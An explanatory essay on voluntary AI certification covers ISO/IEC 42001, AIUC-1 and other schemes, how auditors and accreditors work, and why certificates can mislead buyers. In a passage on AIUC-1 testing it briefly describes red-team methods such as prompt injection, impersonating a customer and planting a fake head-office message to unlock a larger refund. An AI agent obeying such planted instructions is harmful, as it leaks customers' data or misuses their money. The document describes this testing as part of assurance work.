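# Third-party audits and the legitimacy of voluntary AI certification

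## What is a voluntary AI certificate, and who issues it?

A voluntary AI certificate is a written statement by an independent body that an AI product, or the way a company manages its AI, meets published requirements that no law obliges the company to meet. Companies buy these certificates to reassure customers, insurers, regulators and sometimes the general public. Factories have long held certificates for quality management, and makers of electrical goods have long held them for safety. Most of the vocabulary and institutions of AI certification come from those fields. Whether an outsider has good reason to rely on a certificate depends heavily on who issued it, what they examined and who paid them.

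Suppose a bank is thinking of buying an AI customer-service agent, a program that answers customers' questions and can act for them, for instance by issuing a refund. The bank can try the agent for a few weeks, but a trial won't show how the agent behaves over a million conversations, or whether anybody tested last month's update before it went live. The firm selling the agent knows a good deal about both, but has an obvious interest in sounding reassuring. So the firm pays an independent body to check both, and shows the bank the result.

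Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, holds two voluntary AI certificates. The first, announced in *Building trust through responsible AI*, is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for managing AI inside an organisation. The second is for Fin under AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents. The two certificates cover different things, which a buyer could easily miss.

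### Where the idea came from

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had almost no way to check whether the organisations followed them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, proposed third-party auditing as one remedy. Auditors would get privileged, secure access to information that a developer could not publish, and would judge whether its claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. The paper recommended only a task force to research how to conduct and fund such audits. Brundage and colleagues conceded that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems, and they left open whether the audited companies, the larger firms in the industry or taxpayers should pay. They wanted private audits to complement government regulation, not replace it.

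A year later, in *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) based the case for certification on unequal information. The supplier of an AI system knows things that its customers cannot see, such as how thoroughly it tested the system. An accurate certificate gives customers some of that information. It also gives the supplier a reason to behave better, because others can now see and credit its good conduct. There was little certification in practice to study at the time. Of the seven programmes and proposals they reviewed, Malta's government scheme had yet to receive an application, and an Australian proposal seemed to have stalled.

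The third of these early documents, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), came from a working group that began meeting in Toronto and elsewhere in 2021. Its members thought most of what certification required already existed, because experienced certification bodies had been checking complex IT systems for years, but they found that demand was missing. Writing a scheme and training auditors costs money, and nobody will spend it without some sign that buyers will ask for the certificate. The members also doubted that the AI standards then in preparation were ready to be used for certification.

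### Certification, audits, tests and declarations

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two organisations through which national standards bodies agree international standards. The document defines certification as "third-party attestation related to an object of conformity assessment", excluding accreditation. The object is whatever the requirements apply to, such as a product, process, person or organisation. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that the object has been shown to meet the specified requirements.

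The definition sets no minimum for how demanding those requirements must be. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether general or detailed, so a certificate against a weak standard is still a certificate. ISO/IEC also note that the resulting assurance gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. If the bank buys the certified agent and the agent leaks account details, the certificate alone does not give the bank a claim against anyone.

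An audit usually comes before the certification statement. The auditor gathers information about the object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements set in advance. A firm can commission an audit and keep the report private. Certification adds a decision and a statement that others can see.

Model evaluation is narrower than either. It is closest to what ISO/IEC call testing: determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. An evaluator might send the customer-service agent a thousand simulated complaints and count how often it reveals another customer's data. That count becomes evidence for certification when a scheme sets a passing threshold and an independent body decides that the agent has met it.

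If the firm runs the same test and publishes its own statement that the agent passed, it has made a declaration, the term for attestation by the supplier. Cihon and colleagues call this self-certification and warn of the conflict of interest. In the standard vocabulary, "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms. The International Accreditation Forum, the world association of accreditation bodies until 2026, makes this argument in *Self certification is not a real thing*.

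Accreditation is third-party attestation that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment work. Companies often confuse it with certification. When Intercom announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, it described pursuing "industry recognized accreditation", but it had obtained certification from an accredited body.

These definitions depend on a distinction between three kinds of assessor. In first-party assessment, the firm checks itself or hires a consultant who works under its control. Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as the bank's own security team. ISO/IEC also put consumer groups and regulators protecting the public in this class. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, says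 in its glossary that the assessor must be independent of both supplier and customer.

Sources disagree about how independent a third-party auditor must be. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Freiberger and Buchmann, 2024) adopts a stricter definition from earlier work on AI auditing, under which third-party auditors have "no obligation or contractual relationship to the audit target". Hardly any commercial certifier would meet this definition, because the firm under audit hires it. ISO/IEC avoid this problem by using party labels that don't depend on who has a contract with whom. They also define independence (freedom from another's control or authority) separately from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). A certifier can therefore be independent of the firm in the ISO sense and still have a financial reason to want the firm to pass.

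### The chain behind a certificate

The chain begins with a scheme owner, which develops and maintains the requirements and the rules for assessing against them. The scheme owner can be a government, a trade association or a certification body. For ISO/IEC 42001, the nearest equivalent is ISO together with IEC, which publish the standard. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* says that ISO neither certifies anyone nor accredits certifiers, so ISO has not assessed the companies that advertise themselves as "ISO certified".

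Our firm therefore applies to a certification body and signs a contract. The body plans the audit and sends auditors, who hold an opening meeting, collect evidence, write up their findings and present them at a closing meeting. The certification decision is a separate step, followed by surveillance audits and eventually recertification. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* sets out this sequence for management systems. Intercom's certification body was Schellman, and Schellman's accreditation body was ANAB, in the United States.

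Accreditation is optional, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. Certification bodies that seek it usually do so from the national accreditation body of the country where they issue certificates. An unaccredited certification body can therefore issue a certificate naming the same standard as an accredited one. The bank can look up the certificate in IAF CertSearch, which lists only accredited certificates, and should ask why if it is missing.

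Accreditation bodies are themselves assessed. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) took over the work of the two older world associations and launched an arrangement through which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work. To stay in such an arrangement, a body must pass a new evaluation every four years, according to *International recognition*, a guide from IAAC, the regional association for the Americas.

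| Role | In the example | Who pays it | Whom it can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | Publisher of the standard and rules | Varies: buyers of the standard, members, certification fees | Usually nobody in a single case, though it can change the rules for everyone |
| Certification body | Company that issues the certificate | The firm | The auditor, by deciding differently; the firm, by refusing, suspending or withdrawing the certificate |
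| Auditor | Person or team that examines the firm | The certification body | Nobody; the auditor reports findings |
| Accreditation body | Body that vouches for the certifier | Mostly the certification bodies | The certification body, by withdrawing accreditation |
| Certified firm | Seller of the agent | Its customers | Nobody, though it can appeal |
| Relying party | The bank | Nobody in the chain | Nobody, though it can complain or buy elsewhere |

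The firm got certified for the bank's benefit, but the bank has a contract only with the firm. The certifier is paid by the company it judges, and accreditors openly treat this as a hazard. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016), a set of training slides from an American accreditation body, states that "a client paying for certification is a threat to impartiality". In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, only the body that issued a statement can suspend or withdraw it, so an accreditation body that loses confidence in a certifier can act against the certifier but cannot itself cancel the firm's certificate.

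One organisation sometimes holds several roles in a scheme. Cihon and colleagues describe a Danish label for IT security and responsible use of data under which a single organisation, funded by certification fees, would set the criteria, review applications and carry out limited audits. Certified firms can also help develop the standard. Intercom describes itself as a founding technical contributor to AIUC-1, the standard under which it then obtained a certificate for Fin.

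### Four things a certificate can cover

Accreditation bodies hold certifiers to different standards depending on what they certify. European Accreditation's *EA/CC FAQs* (2018) lists ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 for products and ISO/IEC 17024 for persons. There is no separate standard for certifying a single practice, such as how a firm tests its updates, so it falls under the product rules, which BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17067:2013* (2013) extends to processes and services.

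A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs some part of its work. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2014), the draft of the rules for certifying such systems, says a certificate demonstrates that the system conforms to the specified requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and is effectively implemented. The organisation sets this policy and these objectives itself. If our firm decides that one wrongful refund in fifty is tolerable and reliably keeps to that figure, its management system is working as certified even if the bank finds the agent useless, unless the standard rules out that target.

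Standards and accreditation bodies have tried for years to make clear that a management-system certificate does not certify a product. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, about the best-known quality-management standard, warns that a certificate implies neither a superior product nor a certified one. The Schwartz Reisman Institute working group reported that people still often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. Advertising adds to the confusion. Intercom told customers that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gave greater assurance that its AI-driven experiences "are built in a way that's responsible, compliant, and trustworthy". This describes how the company builds things, which is roughly what a management-system audit examines, but a hurried buyer will take it as a statement about Fin.

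A product certificate covers the agent itself. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a firm certified under AIUC-1 receives a certificate, an audit report with evaluation results, and a badge for its website or sales material. This is much closer to what the bank wants to know, but the bank still learns little about the firm's other products or how the firm will handle a problem that nobody tested for. It also can't be sure how the agent will behave after the next update. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group listed gradual change between versions as one of the features of AI that fit poorly with a discipline developed for more static objects. It recommended joint certificates, which would apply to a specific product and also cover the management behind it.

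Certificates for people show that someone has completed a course or passed an examination. The largest AI example in 2021 was Finland's public course, Elements of AI, which over 500,000 people had signed up for. It awarded a certificate to anyone who completed 90 per cent of the exercises and scored at least half marks. Cihon and colleagues rated AI certificates for individuals low on accuracy, because methods for making systems fair or explainable change so quickly that the knowledge behind a certificate becomes outdated. Three of the fourteen experts whom Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed nonetheless proposed certifying individuals instead of processes. But a qualified engineer can work for a badly run firm, or build a bad agent under a tight deadline.

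A certificate for a single practice might confirm that the firm runs every update through a fixed set of tests before release. It would not show how well the agent did on those tests, or whether the firm deals properly with complaints afterwards. In 2021 Cihon and colleagues found no AI programme that certified the management of processes, though they thought it a natural thing to certify.

### What "voluntary" means

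A certificate is voluntary when the firm may lawfully sell its agent without one. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration described both a voluntary regime that helps buyers navigate the market and the alternative, licensing, which makes certification mandatory before release. The agency thought it impractical to require certification for all AI systems, and noted the fear that licensing would protect established companies from newcomers.

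Customers may require a certificate even when the law does not. ISO observes that certification is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries. If the bank's purchasing department requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification, our firm can still decline to get certified, but it will lose the sale. Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, notes that organisations already use management-system certificates to select suppliers and decide who may bid for public and private contracts. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group urged governments and large companies to favour certified AI systems when purchasing. It thought that even informal notice of a requirement a year or two away would create momentum if it came from a big enough agency.

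Insurers can apply similar pressure by refusing to cover companies that lack a certificate, or by charging them more. When the Toronto group wrote, the reinsurer Munich Re was already insuring companies against some failures of AI performance. It was supported by a separate validation service that was working towards permission to issue certificates. Insurance businesses have also begun to help run the schemes. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American accountants' institute and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a joint certification in October 2026, covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. If an underwriter requires its own certificate for cover, our firm can still refuse, provided it can find insurance elsewhere or do without.

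## What do today's AI certificates check, and what do they leave out?

An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 mostly reads documents and interviews staff. The standard requires an organisation to write an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, measure how well these processes work, and fix those that don't. It sets no maximum error rate for a product and doesn't specify any attack that a product must withstand. A firm could in principle be certified without the auditor ever asking its AI customer-service agent a question.

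AIUC-1 requires someone to attack the agent and record what it does. This gives a buyer more direct evidence about the product than the other scheme does, but less about the company behind it. Under both schemes, the firm decides which of its products an auditor examines.

### ISO/IEC 42001, step by step

The firm first decides what the certificate will cover and records this in a scope statement, such as "development and support of customer-service software at the Leeds office". A firm with five AI products may include only one, and the certificate on its website will look much the same as one covering all five. If the bank's agent comes from a team in another office, the certificate does not cover it.

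The standard also has an annex of controls, which are measures for managing risks, such as a rule that engineers record where training data came from. The annex contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult, which was correcting a circulating figure of 70. The firm need not adopt all 38. It assesses its own risks, picks the controls it needs, and explains in a document called the Statement of Applicability why it included or omitted each one. Two firms can therefore hold the same certificate while operating different controls. A firm that rents its model from another company might argue that the controls on training data don't apply to it, and the auditor has to decide whether to accept that argument. The bank will probably have to ask for the Statement of Applicability if it wants to judge for itself.

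The certification body then audits in two stages. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes stage 1 as a review of the management system's documents and design, and stage 2 as an evaluation of how well the system works in practice. For updates to the agent, for example, the auditor reads the firm's release procedure at stage 1 and checks that it covers what the standard asks for. At stage 2, the auditor might pick four updates from the past year, ask for each one's test results and sign-off, and interview the engineer who released one of them. If an update went out without a sign-off, the auditor records a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement.

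Stage 2 typically takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. The certification body issues the certificate once the firm has dealt with any nonconformities.

The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns after twelve and twenty-four months for surveillance audits, which Cloud Security Alliance describes as abbreviated reviews. Each audit focuses on three of the standard's clauses, covering operation, performance evaluation and improvement, and checks a sample of the controls from the annex. A full recertification audit follows at the end of the three years. Sampling keeps the visits short, but a control left out of both samples can go three years between examinations.

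### New rules for the certifiers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 but did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for bodies that certify against it, until July 2025. For the nineteen months in between, certification bodies had only the general rules for management systems in any industry. ISO (2025) says the new standard adds requirements to those rules, intended to ensure that certifiers have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI.

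ISO's final draft requires the certification body to define what its people must know for each job, from reviewing the application to making the final decision. The audit team also needs to know the client's technical area, which can be a field of AI such as language processing, an application such as fraud detection, or both. Because one person may not have all the necessary expertise, the draft allows the certification body to assemble it across a group. For our firm, this should mean at least one auditor who understands how a language model fails, which the general rules would not have guaranteed.

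The draft bars a certification body from selling its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The body also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach a public course if the material is generic, and it may visit a client before the audit if the sole purpose is to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready.

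Checking readiness can easily turn into coaching. DNV, a large certification body, suggests on its page *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* that firms consider a preliminary evaluation by their certifier to "identify and correct nonconformities" before the official process begins. An evaluation that only reports where the firm falls short might comply with the draft's rules. An evaluator who also recommends particular fixes breaks those rules, because the same body will later judge whether the fixes were good enough.

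ISO/IEC 42006 also has a binding annex on audit time. In the draft, the calculation starts from the number of people involved in the life cycle of the client's AI systems, then allows for adjustments. These adjustments matter a lot, because headcount is a sensible guide to how many interviews an auditor needs but a poor guide to how much damage a product can do. A team of twelve can run an agent that talks to millions of people. Auditors can do some of this work remotely. The published edition has separate clauses on remote auditing, on special audits between scheduled visits, and on suspending, withdrawing or narrowing a certificate.

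The draft also requires certification bodies to carry insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. The insurance covers failures to meet ISO/IEC 42001 and, according to a note in the draft, is not product liability cover, so it does little for a bank customer whose details an AI agent leaked.

### Who has accreditation, and how many firms have certificates

Schellman, an American audit company, describes itself as the first body that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI, the British standards and certification company, was the first in the United Kingdom. The national accreditation body, UKAS, accredited it after assessing it during and after a pilot programme. BSI (2025) announced this accreditation on 17 November 2025, together with one from the Dutch accreditation body, but BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification*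 (2026) reported the news in late January 2026. By 9 March, Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) had reported the accreditation of another British certifier. On 10 March, BSI (2026) announced that it had added accreditation from ANAB.

These dates affect how far buyers can rely on an older British certificate. A firm that bought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2024 could not have got a UKAS-accredited one, although accreditation from another country's body may have been available. When BSI announced its own accreditation, it referred to worries about a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers, a warning that benefits BSI commercially if buyers take it seriously.

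Reliable totals for certified firms are harder to find than announcements of certification. In research BSI published in October 2025, 26 per cent of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. Aligning with a standard can mean anything from reading it to passing an audit, so the figure measures interest. KPMG, the first of the four largest accounting firms to certify an AI capability under another standard, AIUC-1, lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other certified companies. The list shows that well-known software companies have bought the certificate, but it does not show how many have tried and failed.

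### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 certificate in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive with no evident stake in the scheme, counts more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They cover risks that older certificates omit, including prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in a message or document, and unauthorised actions, such as refunding an order that was never placed.

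The process starts with choosing an agent. Schellman says firms with several typically begin with those that carry the highest risk, because they act with the most autonomy, handle the most sensitive data or would do the most harm if they failed. AIUC's own team then gathers policies, technical documents and testing procedures, looks for gaps, and works with the firm to close them. Under the draft rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, such help would probably count as forbidden consultancy.

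An audit firm collects evidence that the controls exist and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally approved to audit under the scheme, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. It also says that the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts, which are messages testers write to make it misbehave, before AIUC issues a certificate. According to Fieldguide (2026), a certified maker of audit software, the test scenarios are based on real incidents.

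*What is AIUC-1*, published by ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, describes some of the requirements. The security domain includes resistance to attack by outside testers, limits on what the agent may do and control over who can access it. The safety domain requires a written classification of risks, testing before release, safeguards against biased, deceptive or offensive output, and a way to pass high-risk cases to a human.

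The process takes about four to eight weeks according to Schellman, and four to ten according to Fin. The certificate lasts twelve months, but Fin says it stays valid only with technical testing at least every three months, a much tighter schedule than ISO/IEC 42001's. According to Zeltser, the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit, so a bank that checks only the certificate in November may be seeing results from January. He advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

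He also found two weaknesses in what the scheme examines. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, and therefore which tools, data flows and uses the audit covers. Some controls in the safety and society domains also call for judgement, and documents alone can satisfy them. A certified firm's agent may have withstood thousands of attempts to steal data from it, while the firm met a requirement about wider social harm by writing a policy.

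Nearly everyone else who describes AIUC-1 in detail either sells the audits or holds the certificate. Their accounts of the procedure agree on the main steps and may be accurate, but the claim that the tests are rigorous comes mostly from people who benefit if buyers believe it. Independent researchers could test that claim by attacking certified and uncertified agents in the same way and comparing the failures.

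*AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), from The Professions Cloud, describes a joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's examination of how a service company controls matters such as the security of its customers' data, and it does not cover risks specific to AI agents. The combination is not entirely new, since Fieldguide already held a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate separately. The joint offering was announced in October, but the Journal of Accountancy describes it as still in a pilot phase, with the full launch expected in early 2027.

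### Ethics, training data and newsrooms

The CertifAIEd programme run by IEEE, the engineers' association, assesses AI products against ethical criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An IEEE-authorised assessor examines the evidence, and a certifier decides whether to grant the mark. IEEE also uses the CertifAIEd name for a qualification for individuals, so a buyer should check whether a supplier's certificate covers its product or only an employee.

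The programme assesses the product more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does, and it covers matters that an adversarial test could easily miss, such as whether a customer can find out why the agent refused a refund. Its weakness is that people disagree about what transparency and fairness require. An assessor can check that the firm measured its agent's refusals across groups of customers, but somebody still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

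Fairly Trained, a non-profit organisation, certifies only that the developer of a generative AI model had permission to use its training data. The data must be licensed for training, openly licensed, in the public domain or owned by the developer. A developer that relies on a copyright exception, such as fair use in American law, does not qualify, even if a court would side with it. Musicians and illustrators can immediately understand what the certificate means. Certification relies mainly on the developer's written account of where its data came from, which an outsider would struggle to check against the model itself. The certificate does not cover how the model behaves, so a certified music generator may still produce abusive lyrics.

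The Alliance for Audited Media, which has long verified newspapers' circulation figures, offers an Ethical AI certificate to publishers and other media companies. The certificate covers how a company governs its own use of AI, for instance whether it has rules on disclosure and human review. It shows advertisers and readers that a newsroom has a system for catching invented quotations, but not whether that system worked on a particular article.

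Both schemes openly describe their scope as narrow. But the wording on their badges can mislead, because "fairly trained" and "ethical AI" suggest much more to a casual reader than the requirements cover.

### One agent, two certificates

Suppose our firm puts its customer-service agent through both main schemes. The agent runs on a language model the firm rents from a large developer. It can look up an order, read the customer's account and issue refunds of up to £200.

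For ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor asks how the firm identified the danger of wrongful refunds, who decided that £200 was a safe limit, and what happened the last time a customer complained. The firm produces its risk assessment, minutes of the meeting and a complaints log. The auditor picks several complaints from the log and checks whether anybody investigated each one and changed anything. The firm passes if its plan met the standard and it did what it had planned. The auditor learns a good deal about whether the firm notices its mistakes, but very little about how often the agent makes them.

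For AIUC-1, testers impersonate another customer and ask the agent for that customer's address. They paste in a fake message from head office authorising a larger refund, ask about a returns policy that does not exist to see whether the agent invents one, and try to provoke it into abuse. The auditor also reads the code and configuration to confirm that the software enforces the £200 limit, so that a customer can't persuade the agent to exceed it. If the agent fails a test, the firm can fix the fault before it affects the certificate. The bank then has evidence of how the tested version of this agent behaves under attack.

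The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could remain valid while the agent caused harm. The agent might misstate the refund rules at a rate the firm had decided to tolerate. It might reveal account details in response to a trick the firm's testers never thought of, since the standard requires a reasonable process for finding such faults but cannot guarantee that the process will find them. Or the harm might come from a voice version of the agent that the firm left out of the certificate's scope.

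AIUC-1 testers would have a fair chance of catching the first two faults, but they could easily miss a rare one. If a fault appears in one ordinary conversation in 10,000, and testers hold 3,000 conversations of the same kind, the chance that they never see it is 0.9999^3000, or about 74 per cent. Over a million conversations, the same fault would affect about 100 customers. Adversarial testers do better than this when they guess correctly where the fault lies, but no better, or worse, when it arises in polite, ordinary conversations that they had no reason to try.

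Unfairness often can't be seen in a single conversation. If the agent wrongly denies slightly more refunds to customers who write in imperfect English, the pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of real decisions, and a battery of test attacks is poorly suited to that. Other faults come from how the bank installs the agent. Once the bank connects the agent to its payment system, the agent has powers that it may not have had when AIUC tested it. Zeltser therefore recommends that buyers identify exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and warns that a vague scope such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses.

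Holding both certificates closes some of these gaps, as Zeltser also argues, because ISO/IEC 42001 adds evidence about how the agent is managed. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 says that a product certification scheme can use a management-system certificate to avoid checking the same thing twice. But a fault can still go undetected, particularly if it is rare, lies in the buyer's own set-up, or arises after the audits.

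### Why the findings go out of date

Unlike a toaster, our agent may change after it passes a safety test. The developer of the underlying model might replace it with a newer version that follows instructions more readily, including those an attacker has hidden in an email. The firm might add a tool that lets the agent change a customer's address, so that a previously harmless mistake about someone's identity could let a thief redirect parcels. Even if the firm changes nothing, the bank might start using an agent built for questions about lost cards to answer questions about debt.

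The attackers change as well. Sensiba says AIUC updates its AIUC-1 standard every quarter to keep up with AI capabilities, new research and real incidents. This is sensible, but two certificates issued nine months apart may rest on different requirements.

The yearly surveillance visits under ISO/IEC 42001 are better suited to catching faults in the organisation than faults in the product. Good procedures decay slowly, as staff leave and deadlines press, so a yearly visit has a reasonable chance of catching the decline. But a firm that updates its AI agent every week releases about 52 updates between visits. If one of them went wrong, an auditor who examines five at random has roughly a one in ten chance of picking it, and may then find only that the firm filled in the forms correctly.

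Quarterly retesting reduces the gap to about 13 updates. The testers also don't need to know what changed, because the agent's behaviour can reveal a change that the model's developer made without telling the firm. Like any test, a retest can miss faults, and faults can also persist between retests. A fault that appears the day after a retest can last three months before the next one could find it, and a fault that appears at a random time will last six weeks on average.

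A different approach would attach conditions to each conclusion and let it lapse when a condition fails. The report on our agent might state that it resisted data theft on a named model version, with three named tools, for retail customers writing in English. If the firm adds a tool, that conclusion lapses until somebody tests the agent again, but conclusions that don't depend on the tools stand. The bank would always know which conclusions the evidence still supported.

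Conditions that make an audit's conclusions lapse when the AI system changes would be hard to apply in practice. A firm that updates weekly would lose those conclusions weekly unless the scheme exempted small changes, and firms would press for a generous definition of small. Someone would also have to report the changes. The general ISO rules for certifying management systems already require a certified organisation to tell its certifier about matters that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. But a new model can leave the management system unchanged, so the firm could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. The conditions also wouldn't help if the firm itself didn't know that something had changed.

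For an agent with power over money or personal data, it would probably be best to retest after any change of model, tools or use, and also on a fixed schedule to catch undeclared changes. AIUC-1's quarterly tests provide the scheduled retests. A buyer who wants retests after changes today can use the contract to require the firm to report such changes and share the new test results.

| Scheme | What it covers | Main evidence and rechecks | Harm it could miss |
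|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI, within a scope it chooses | Documents, interviews and sampled records; yearly surveillance, full audit every three years | A badly behaved product from a well-run firm |
| AIUC-1 | A named AI agent and the controls around it | Review of code, configuration and logs, plus adversarial tests; yearly audit, tests at least every three months | Rare faults, unfair patterns in ordinary use, the buyer's own set-up |
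| AICPA and AIUC joint offering | An AI system or agent and the service company's controls | SOC 2 examination combined with AIUC-1; in pilot until early 2027 | Much the same product faults as AIUC-1 |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | An AI product's transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Authorised assessor's review against ethical criteria | Harms outside the four areas, such as many security faults |
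| Fairly Trained | Permission to use a model's training data | Developer's written account of its data sources | Anything the model does after training |
| Ethical AI certificate | A media company's own use of AI | Review of how the company governs that use | A false story that its checks failed to catch |

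## Does a certificate tell buyers anything about quality?

A certificate could be good news for the bank because better vendors are more likely to get certified, or because the work of getting certified makes vendors better. These claims need different evidence. If certified agents leak less customer data than uncertified ones, the certificate does identify better agents. But this doesn't show that certification improved any of them, because careful firms may be more likely to seek it.

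The bank wants an agent that keeps account details private, and it hardly matters whether the vendor was already careful or became careful because of the audit. The distinction should matter much more to a government deciding whether to promote certification, because a scheme that only identifies careful firms may send them some extra business but does not make careless firms more careful.

Older certificates have a mixed record on the first claim. One of the best-known seals on the early internet went disproportionately to bad websites. The record on the second claim is more encouraging, although the studies can't fully separate the effect of a certificate from the characteristics of the firms that seek one.

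### Why good sellers want a certificate

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to explain what goes wrong when only sellers know the quality of their goods. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, so both sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars keep theirs too.

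In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so both could gain from the sale of any car. But at a price of 1, owners offer only the cars worth up to 1 to them. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, who therefore won't pay 1. At any other price, the average car on offer is also worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

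Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. He thought diplomas and other qualifications also certified quality, but noted that the certifier has to be credible.

The bank is in a worse position than a car buyer, who will soon find out whether the gearbox works. Cihon and colleagues distinguish credence attributes from Potemkin attributes. Outsiders can detect credence attributes, such as whether an AI system is biased, only at great cost or after many observations. They can't detect Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly the vendor tested its agent, without inside information. The bank might find a bias against some customers by going through a few thousand of its own records, but it can't learn from them which tests the vendor ran.

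### Who applies for a certificate

A certificate is evidence that a vendor is sound only if sound vendors are more likely to hold one than unsound vendors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derives this condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. A scheme can fail even this weak requirement, because who holds a certificate depends on which vendors apply as well as which pass.

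Suppose a certificate brings a vendor a benefit B and costs c to apply for, counting the audit fee and staff time. A sound vendor passes with probability s and an unsound one with probability q. A vendor applies if its expected benefit is greater than c. That benefit is sB for a sound vendor and qB for an unsound one, so only sound vendors apply when qB < c < sB.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certificate brings £100,000 in extra profit and that 95 per cent of sound vendors pass the audit. If only 10 per cent of unsound vendors pass, any cost between £10,000 and £95,000 will deter unsound vendors but not sound ones. If 60 per cent of them pass, the cost has to be between £60,000 and £95,000. At a cost of £40,000, only sound vendors would apply for the strict audit, but both kinds would apply for the lax one.

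Letting vendors try again doesn't change this condition if their chances stay the same. Each attempt costs c and wins B with probability q, so if the first isn't worth making, neither is the second. Coaching does change the condition, because an unsound vendor that learns what the auditor looks for can raise its q without becoming sounder.

A scheme could also discourage unsound vendors by charging more, but this would be a poor substitute for a strict audit. The certificate might be worth only £30,000 to a small vendor with few customers. Even if that vendor is sound, it expects to gain only £28,500, so it won't pay a £40,000 fee.

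### A worked example

In practice, some unsound vendors will always apply, perhaps because they don't know they are unsound. The bank then has to work out how likely a certified vendor is to be sound. The numbers here are also invented, since nobody outside the schemes knows the true ones.

Suppose 60 per cent of vendors are sound and every vendor applies. If 95 per cent of the sound vendors pass, that is 57 per cent of all applicants. If 10 per cent of the unsound vendors pass, that is another 4 per cent. So 61 per cent of applicants get a certificate, and seeing one raises the bank's confidence that a vendor is sound from 0.60 to 0.93 (57 divided by 61).

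If the audit instead passes 60 per cent of the unsound vendors, those that pass make up 24 per cent of all applicants rather than 4 per cent, and the probability that a certified vendor is sound falls to 57 divided by 81, or 0.70. The bank still learns something from the certificate, but probably less than it thinks.

Finally, suppose that unsound vendors are also more likely to apply than sound ones, so that only 40 per cent of applicants are sound. With the lax audit, the probability that a certified vendor is sound is 38 divided by 74, or 0.51. This is lower than the 0.60 the bank would get by choosing a vendor at random.

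| Applicants that are sound | Sound applicants that pass | Unsound applicants that pass | Probability that a certified vendor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 10% | 0.93 |
| 60% | 95% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 95% | 60% | 0.51 |
| 40% | 95% | 10% | 0.86 |

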